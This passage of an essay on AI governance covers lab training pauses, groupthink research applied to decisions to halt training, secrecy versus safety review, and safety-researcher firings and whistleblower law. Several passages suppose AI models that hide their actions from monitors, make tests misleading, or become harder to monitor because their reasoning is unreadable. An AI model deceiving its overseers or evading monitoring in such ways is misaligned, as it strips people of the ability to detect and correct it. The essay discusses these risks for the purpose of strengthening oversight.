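These pauses show that a company without a large lead can stop some work for a few weeks, but not that it would stop everything for a year. Still, six weeks is most of a typical lead, which lasts about seven. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

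Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious loss. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cautions that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

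In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests. He thinks that at other times it does not, or circumstances force its decision. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise depends heavily on what Anthropic's leaders believe and whether anyone can change their minds.

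### The view from above the companies

OpenAI told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra, but a White House official said it had done so voluntarily. The government has shown little interest in ordering a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

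If the United States had merged its AI companies into a national project that summer, the decision whether to pause would have moved from executives who did pause to an administration that said it could not. A different president might decide differently, but moving authority upwards can make a pause less likely.

### The staff letter

That summer, employees of several AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for more coordination over the speed of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

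The attack explains OpenAI's summer pause more simply than the letter does, since Altman had already said by 30 July that the breach had forced the company to pause training. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed the letter, so it did not come purely from below. It asked companies to coordinate, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused on their own.

Pressure from staff may have mattered more afterwards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security incidents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting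 new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could have freed some chips for customers, so concern for safety may not have been the only motive.

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted stronger action on safety than their leaders were taking. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays that some insiders wanted to halt training, while others thought the companies could fix the problems. Some feared that executives would put profits first. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt.

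On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that all developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until researchers became better at understanding and monitoring AI. He did not say what the initial limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea within days of releasing a new model.

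The letter and the interviews suggest that many staff would support a leader who ordered a pause, but they are weaker evidence that staff can force one. When some employees wanted a full halt and executives preferred shorter or partial pauses, the executives' preference prevailed.

### What a fair sample would need

Nixon, de Klerk, Truman and the Soviet programme cannot show how often leaders stop dangerous technology. They are only four cases, two in which the government stopped and two in which it went ahead, and writers usually choose famous cases like these because they illustrate a point. The AI pauses are also a biased sample, because companies have good reasons to publicize their caution and say little about the times they rejected it.

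Halts ordered by presidents are also easier to find than halts by junior staff. Suppose top leaders are responsible for 20 out of every 100 halts and people below them for the other 80. If historians hear about nine in ten of the leaders' halts but only one in ten of the others, they will know of 18 from the top and eight from below. Leaders would then seem responsible for about 70 percent of halts instead of 20 percent.

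A fairer study would first list dangerous projects that had reached a similar decision point, such as a failed safety test, and only then look up what happened next. The list would include projects that continued without debate and projects that a laboratory manager quietly cancelled. For each one, researchers would record who first proposed stopping, who could have blocked that, what the leader knew and how close the nearest rival seemed. They would also check several years later whether the work had really ended, since the CIA's toxin took five years to come to light.

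Secret programmes would still be missing from the evidence, and leaders may behave worst in them. AI companies could at least make the next study easier by keeping a record of every request to halt a run, including those managers refused, and giving embedded evaluators a copy.

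## Whether small, cohesive groups decide badly in a crisis

Whoever has the final say over a halt will usually consult a few people first. In an AI company, these might be the heads of research and safety, a board member and an official. They may have worked together for years, and they may have only an hour to decide. The psychologist Irving Janis thought close-knit groups like this were especially likely to make bad decisions.

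### Janis's theory

Janis, in *Groupthink*, used that word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree so much that they stop looking realistically at their options. He thought the main cause was cohesion, meaning the members' attachment to one another and to the group. (Cohesion is different from coherence. Executives who dislike each other can still run a company in which everyone carries out orders.)

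Janis eventually listed six other conditions that make groupthink more likely. Four describe the group: it has little contact with outsiders, its leader promotes a favourite option, it has no methodical way of deciding, and its members share an outlook. The other two describe its situation: its members are under great stress from an outside threat, and their confidence is low, perhaps because of a recent failure.

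Janis also described eight symptoms. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and see their opponents as wicked, weak or stupid. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become what he called mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Janis expected a group like this to make poor decisions for several reasons. It considers few options, often only two. It does not reconsider its first choice when it learns of new risks, or look for ways to improve the options it rejected. It ignores experts in its own organization, favours facts that support its plan, and does not prepare for what could go wrong.

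### Two decisions about Cuba

Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy and his advisers had assumed that they could hide American involvement, that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, and that his army was too weak to dislodge the exiles. According to Janis, none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about Castro's forces.

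The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, had sent Kennedy a memo with strong objections but said little in meetings. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked members to vote one by one but did not call on Schlesinger. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger at a party that the president had made up his mind and everyone should now help him. Secretary of State Dean Rusk never told the group that three officials outside it also objected.

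Nearly the same people handled the missile crisis eighteen months later, which Janis considered a success. Kennedy had ordered a review after the failed invasion and changed how the group worked. According to Harvard Business Review (2020), he wanted each adviser to act as a "skeptical generalist" and consider the problem as a whole. Adam Smith, Esq. (2005), a website for lawyers, reproduces the management scholar Michael Roberto's comparison, in which Kennedy attends every critical meeting about the Bay of Pigs but deliberately misses the first ones about the missiles. This slightly exaggerates the difference, since Kennedy's own tapes show him at two missile meetings on the first day. He stayed away from several over the next few days, while his advisers wrote out the cases for a blockade and an air strike and criticized each other's drafts.

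Much of the flattering picture of these meetings comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) questions the memoir's heroic account and notes that Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put it together. On the tapes of the first day, Robert Kennedy wonders aloud about finding a pretext for an invasion, such as a sunken ship.

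Other scholars doubt that the group was as open-minded as Janis thought. The psychologist Clark McCauley divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The advisers quickly agreed to respond militarily, which he classed as groupthink, and only then considered carefully which military response to choose. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the group mistook the missiles for part of a wider plot against West Berlin. She adds that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser because he favoured a peaceful settlement.

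The records of the Bay of Pigs raise a different problem for the theory. They suggest that Kennedy judged the invasion largely by its political consequences, including the damage to his reputation if he cancelled it. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, also admitted in unpublished notes that the planners expected Kennedy to do whatever was necessary once the invasion was in danger of failing. If so, a group with no desire for harmony might have made the same mistake. Similarly, if an AI director keeps training because investors expect a new model, livelier debate among her advisers may not change her mind.

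### What the tests found

Janis based his theory on a few famous cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies that tested parts of the theory on small groups. Experimenters varied cohesion by bringing together friends or strangers, offering a prize to the best group, or falsely telling members that their personalities matched. Some also trained people to lead in a directive or an open style.

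In one of these experiments, by Flowers, groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each member knew some facts that the others did not. Groups with directive leaders brought out fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, but cohesion made no difference to either.

Leana asked groups to decide the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's solution, although members privately agreed with it less. A director who needs her staff to obey a halt for months could easily mistake this acceptance for support.

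*Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) found that groups whose leaders promoted a solution decided sooner but discussed fewer facts.

Cohesion did little harm in these studies. In three of the studies that Esser reviewed, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. When Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994, they found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Cohesion may have been harmful in larger groups when it came simply from members liking one another, but not when it came from commitment to the task.

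Esser also describes a 1992 test of the theory by Tetlock and colleagues on ten historical cases. Raters read historians' accounts of each decision and did a Q-sort, arranging a fixed set of statements about the group from least to most accurate. The researchers then compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful deliberation. All seven of Janis's own cases fitted the pattern he had assigned to them. President Carter's decision to try to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not look like groupthink, but the mission failed and eight servicemen died, so a careful group can still make a disastrous decision.

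Tetlock and colleagues modelled the causes and found that a group's pressure for agreement was strongly linked to faults in its structure and procedure, and weakly linked to cohesion and a threatening situation. Their support for Janis's classifications is weaker than it looks, because they and Janis both relied on historians' accounts.

The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow examined more cases. They started from 19 Cold War crises in which Herek, Janis and Huth had found that more faults in deliberation went with worse outcomes for the United States. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, traced those faults to five conditions:

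- no tradition of impartial leadership
- no tradition of methodical procedure
- an inflated view of the group
- closed-mindedness
- pressure to agree

Whether members were alike, or had recently failed, did not matter.

For *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), the same two researchers coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes. Groups that were better structured and handled information better had better outcomes, while stress and lack of time mattered very little. Different people judged the process and the outcome, which strengthens the finding. Still, the historians who wrote the case studies knew how each episode ended and may have looked harder for faults in the failures.

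| Janis's condition | Laboratory groups | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | No overall effect on decision quality | Weak link |
| Leader who promotes an option | Fewer facts and solutions discussed in most studies | Linked to faulty decisions |
| No methodical procedure | Some support in three studies out of four | Linked to faulty decisions |
| Little contact with outsiders | One study, with mixed results | One of McCauley's best predictors |
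| Members who share an outlook | Not tested directly | Researchers disagree |
| Stress and time pressure | Threats led some groups to worse decisions | Little or no link |

The evidence for groupthink theory is best on the harm done by poor procedure and by leaders who push their own solution. Close relationships within the group seem mostly harmless, and may even make it easier to speak up. The theory as a whole is much less secure. *Beyond Fiasco*, a critique by Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, argues that a study should count as support only if all the conditions and symptoms appear together. Esser thinks this is too strict, since some symptoms may not apply to every situation. But even in 2011, Rose thought researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, as he wrote in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*.

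Disagreement can also go too far. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) studied the leaders of seven Fortune 500 companies. Successful teams often had strong, opinionated leaders, and unsuccessful ones sometimes argued until they split into factions. *The Polythink Syndrome*, by Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne, describes the same failure in presidential advisory groups, where every member pushes a different policy and the group does nothing. If an AI company's advisers deadlocked in this way over whether to halt training, the training would continue.

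### How to get useful disagreement

The political scientist Alexander George wanted leaders to use the disagreements that already exist between departments. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) gives the leader three jobs to do before she decides. She makes sure that somebody argues for each serious option, makes up for differences in the advocates' resources, and corrects faults in the process. Making up for differences in resources might be expensive in an AI company, because a head of safety may need her own analysts and computing power to argue on equal terms with the head of research.

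George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but were hard to evaluate because governments had applied them unevenly.

Appointing one person to object takes less effort. The Catholic Church made this a formal job in 1587, when it gave a "devil's advocate" the task of arguing against candidates for sainthood. Janis recommended having at least one such critic at every meeting that weighs policy options. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that an appointed critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

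Nemeth (2001), in *Improving decision making by means of dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate and with no dissent. She describes the method in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat at computers separated by partitions and discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, but the experimenters had written every message that participants saw. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a much higher sum than the others, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using identical arguments in both cases. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

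A second experiment compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. One advocate was known to hold the view she argued, so she differed from the sincere dissenter only because the experimenter had asked her to play the part. None of the three kinds significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions that participants produced afterwards. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones.

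Other experiments had similar results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups with real differences of opinion were less likely than groups with a devil's advocate to look only for information that supported their view. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Identifying the best candidate required combining facts that different members held. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever chose the best one, while groups that began by disagreeing did better, even when no member had initially favored the best candidate.

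An AI company therefore needs a critic who means what she says, even if she is not always right. A permanent head of safety may have trouble being seen that way if colleagues come to think that objecting is just her job. Bill Moyers, an aide to President Johnson with doubts about Vietnam, could keep speaking, but everyone already knew what he would say, and Johnson used to greet him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

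If a group has no sincere dissenter, the closest substitute takes time. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it. Ordinary devil's advocacy can also be slow. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups that had to draw up a plan. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups that debated a plan against a counterplan, but they took longer to finish.

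### Five advisers and an ambiguous warning

Suppose a monitor reports that a model may be hiding some of its actions. The head of research thinks the logs are faulty, the head of safety is unsure, and a launch is a week away. Suppose the model is in fact dangerous. Like the five reviewers in the earlier example, each of the director's five advisers has a 70 percent chance of recognizing this when judging alone.

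If the advisers write down their views before anyone speaks, a majority will warn the director 84 percent of the time. If she instead opens the meeting by calling the report a false alarm, and each adviser who would have objected has an even chance of keeping quiet, a majority will warn her only 24 percent of the time. At least one person will still speak up 88 percent of the time, but she will probably take that person for an isolated pessimist.

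Written opinions help when people are hiding their doubts, as McCauley thinks they were before the Bay of Pigs. He thinks that in most of Janis's other cases, members had come to share the group's view, and a secret ballot would only have confirmed it. When that happens, the director needs new people, such as a second team that examines the raw logs without hearing the first team's explanation.

She can also reduce the time pressure by stopping the run before the meeting. The advisers then have days to decide whether to restart it, which is long enough for a second team to work and for what Janis called a "second-chance" meeting, where everyone states their remaining doubts before the final choice. She would find it harder to gain time if the model were already running a hospital's defences.

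These experiments and cases are an imperfect guide to such a meeting. Participants in laboratory groups have usually just met and spend only an hour or so together. They do not risk a career or a fortune in shares by objecting, so the pressure to keep quiet may be much greater in an AI company. Cabinets have more at stake, but their members represent departments with their own interests and often have to guess what a foreign leader intends. AI researchers can sometimes settle a dispute by running another test, although a deceptive model could make that test misleading too.

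The finding that time pressure matters little is especially hard to apply to an AI developer. Kennedy had almost a week before he announced the blockade, while an AI agent might do serious damage within an hour. The experiments also don't cover groups whose members all ask the same AI system for advice. Five members might then all write down the AI's opinion, and an AI told to argue the other side could be no more effective than a person assigned to play devil's advocate.

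### Hearing an objection without giving it a veto

On 27 October 1962, Khrushchev publicly offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Kennedy's tapes show that he thought most people would consider this a fair trade and that most of his advisers opposed it. He heard them out. That evening he met a smaller group and sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador privately that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. If each adviser had held a veto, Kennedy probably could not have made that promise.

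A leader may be able to get good advice and still decide quickly. An AI director, for example, could let others speak first, fund a rival team and hold a second meeting before a restart, and still decide alone. These steps would take a little time, and she would lose the comfort of early agreement. Giving every adviser a veto could even make the discussion worse. Esser cites an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

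The director could also hold her advisers accountable for their advice. In experiments by Kroon and colleagues, groups whose members expected to be accountable for a decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects only among men. If advisers had to explain their written opinions to an outside evaluator later, they would have a reason to think for themselves, and the director's authority would be unchanged.

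None of this restrains a director who means to abuse her power, because she can choose advisers who have no objections. A restart should therefore still need other people's consent. An embedded evaluator could also check the timestamp on each written opinion to see whether the advisers gave their views before hearing hers.

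## Whether secrecy blinds safety review

A director's advisers can warn her only about dangers they know of, but a dominant AI actor has a strong reason to tell most people very little. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that copied them could erase the actor's lead almost at once. A stolen research method would do less damage but could still shorten that lead by months.

Compartmentalization limits what one spy or careless employee can reveal. It also makes some dangers harder to see, because the facts that reveal them may be split among teams and might look harmless separately. For example, one team might know what behaviour a model's training rewarded, another might have noticed gaps in its logs, and a third might know which outside computers it can reach.

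Suppose each person with full information has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year and a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of everyone else.

| People with full information | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 55% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

Expanding a safety review from 40 people to 200 makes it much more likely that someone finds the flaw, but expanding it further to 1,000 mostly adds risk of a leak. Nobody knows the real figures, and reviewers with similar training may all miss the same thing, but a few hundred well-chosen people might do nearly as well as a much larger group.

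### Two laboratories, two policies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, wanted each worker to know only what his job required. Most of the tens of thousands of people who worked at the uranium enrichment plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making.

In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in water, because water slows neutrons down. Such a reaction would not have destroyed the town, but the radiation could have killed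 people nearby.

Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain how to store the uranium safely. He told the officers in charge that workers could not follow a list of rules unless they understood the reasons for them. One officer thought about it for several minutes and then let him explain.

Feynman told the story decades later and may have embellished it, but the hazard was real. In 1958, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at an Oak Ridge plant and started a chain reaction. It exposed eight workers to radiation, but all of them survived.

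At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow wider discussion, including a weekly colloquium on work across the laboratory. This openness probably helped in 1944, when tests showed that the planned plutonium weapon would not work and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around a different design within weeks.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British team that August, worked on the new design. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A dominant AI actor with a two-year lead could lose most of it to similar spying.

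Stricter rules might not have stopped Fuchs, who needed to know the design to do his job. Compartmentalization also failed to keep spies out of Oak Ridge. The Soviet agent George Koval had a safety job there, measuring radiation, which took him into many of the buildings. His case counts against giving safety reviewers wide access.

### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor's power surged instead of falling. The button drove control rods into the core to absorb neutrons, but each rod had a graphite section below it. When a rod started from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there.

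Specialists had seen this effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the designers then told other plants that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but did not do so. They apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl did not know about the effect, or how much safety depended on keeping enough rods in the core.

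In its first report, in 1986, the advisory group had relied on Soviet accounts and mostly blamed the operators. INSAG-7 still criticized the operators but put much more weight on the reactor's design. Secrecy was part of the problem, since Soviet authorities had kept quiet about a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, but the designers' complacency in 1983 might have done as much harm in an open organization.

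The operators also needed different information than a spy would want. They could have run the reactor more safely if they had known that the shutdown rods could briefly raise its power, and that fact would not have helped anyone build a bomb. An AI project could likewise warn its engineers that a model sometimes hides its actions from the monitors, without explaining how to train the model.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

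Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, makes a broader case against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. His argument, written in 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that builds artificial general intelligence will be able to hide it for some months, particularly if AI does most of the research and the project needs few people.
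2. Its leaders will want to hide it, because they fear public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.
3. Only a few dozen people will then be responsible for finding out whether the system is safe. An even smaller group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously.
4. Some misaligned systems will try to stop people from noticing the fault, and missing one of these could be enough for a catastrophe.
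5. The likeliest result is a misaligned system that this small group believes is aligned. If the system is in fact aligned, the group will have unprecedented power.

He expects the company to bring in the White House, partly as protection against whistleblowers. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew about it would be more likely to consider the whistleblower a traitor. That president would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak.

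Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening through spying. The Manhattan Project, he points out, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (A few congressional leaders did learn of it in 1944.)

He would still keep the model itself secret. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, and let employees publicly criticize the safety case without approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model used internally. The same few people would still make the decisions, so a director could still order a halt, and these measures would mostly make it harder for her to ignore evidence that she should.

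One objection to openness is that it would speed up other developers. Test scores show rivals what is possible and help them raise money. Employees' comments could point them towards the right research, and they could train their own models on the outputs that outside researchers receive. Kokotajlo replies that most of the information in a published safety case would either be known to China already through spying or not help it go faster. He thinks companies and governments exaggerate the harm openness would do.

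His reply is more convincing about the Chinese government than about other American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as well as a state does. It also applies to some kinds of information better than others. Giving 10,000 people access could give Chinese developers more outputs to copy, even if they already knew all about the safety case. Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's description still needed four years to get a bomb because they had to produce the plutonium, whereas a rival with enough chips could use a stolen, finished AI model immediately.

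### The firings at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Part of the background was the chain of thought, the intermediate steps an AI model writes out before it acts, which people can read to see what the model is trying to do. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI had changed the internal design of its models so that they could think for longer between written steps. The change seems to make the models more capable and may make their reasoning harder to follow.

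The design was therefore both a valuable trade secret and a possible safety problem. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had raised concerns inside OpenAI about designs of this kind. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to avoid architectures that hide the scratchpad. He says that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt had also dealt with Korbak during METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

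On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the new technique, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff suspected Greenblatt and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

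OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also says that each did so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns. OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust that their public letter did not describe, but it did not say what the breach was.

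Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they were the source for The Information and say they believed their outside contacts were part of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him he talked too much to safety organizations. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She still had access from earlier recruiting work, despite having asked for its removal, and says she reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

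The public evidence does not settle who is right. Leaks are harder to investigate when an employee uses an unapproved app with disappearing messages. But OpenAI said the app was not the only reason for the firings, and Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. The letter also says OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with investigators during the METR inquiry. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

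*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported an earlier case from 2024, in which OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher. Aschenbrenner says his alleged leak was a pretext and that OpenAI actually fired him for taking a security warning to the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what he was supposed to have done, and that this made the company look worse. OpenAI may have decided to say less this time, although Mowshowitz accepts that it could have legal and ethical reasons for silence.

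The firings could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, whether or not they were retaliation. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI would have a strong incentive to deny retaliation even if it had retaliated, so its staff can infer little from the denial. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. In the earlier example, evaluators had a 41 percent chance of finding evidence of abuse with an employee's tip and a 5 percent chance without one. If the chance of getting a tip fell from 80 to 20 percent, their overall chance would fall from 34 to 12 percent.

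Speaking up inside the company may not be enough either, because executives can hear a warning and carry on, as they appear to have done at OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain the firings. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

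### What the law protects

An American AI employee who warns the government about a dangerous model has only patchy legal protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees. Other federal laws protect private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and training a model that might escape its developer's control may not be illegal.

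California's SB 53 protects staff at frontier AI developers who work on serious safety risks and report what they reasonably believe is a danger of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Staff can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates.

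The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

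Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December.

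State protection could change too. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a federal package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Representative Lori Trahan has since been reworking the main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, so it would override only weaker state laws.

Even a good law usually helps an employee only after she has lost her job, and she may struggle to prove why she lost it. Money can also keep people quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the demand.

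### Dissent that stays secret

An employee can report a danger without making it public. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send confidential objections through the State Department's Dissent Channel, and senior officials have to respond. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, 23 members of the embassy staff there used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Their warning reached the department's leaders, but the channel gave them no veto over the withdrawal.

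The channel's rules forbid retaliation, but they have not always protected dissenters. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, lost his post in 1971 after he sent Washington his staff's protest against the US government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army.

American intelligence staff can take a classified complaint to an inspector general. If the inspector general finds it urgent and credible, the head of the agency is supposed to send it to Congress's intelligence committees within seven days. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Congress received it only after the dispute became public. An employee's complaint about the director of an AI developer should therefore go straight to a board member or official whom the director cannot dismiss, and the director should have no power to withhold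 it.

### Protecting the model but sharing the danger

A project could guard its model files closely and still let reviewers learn almost everything about how the model behaves. Reviewers could run tests on secure machines, read the training records and question any team without being able to copy the model. If two people had to approve every transfer of the files, a reviewer like Koval could still steal ideas but would find it much harder to steal the model.

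Architecture is the hardest case. Anthropic keeps it from METR because it might leak, but a new architecture may be the reason a model's scratchpad has become unreadable. METR could notice the change from the model's outputs but might be unable to explain it or predict whether the next model would be worse. A few reviewers with security clearance could study the design inside the company and publish only their conclusion about whether people can still monitor the model. These reviewers would need secure jobs with another employer, because they would be the only outsiders able to contradict the developer.

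Staff would also need written rules about what they may tell these reviewers, and an approved way to send them messages that the company's managers cannot read. If OpenAI had provided both, it would have been easier to tell whether Korbak and Balesni had broken the rules. The company would still have to investigate real leaks, but an independent official could search the messages for stolen designs and keep the rest from managers.

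A developer could test whether wide access helps reviewers by planting 40 known flaws in training records and models kept apart from any system in real use. It would randomly assign half the flaws to reviewers who can see everything and the other half to equally skilled reviewers who see only one team's work. If the first group found 16 of its 20 flaws and the second found eight, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The flaws would have to resemble real ones, and some should be visible only to someone who combined facts from several teams.

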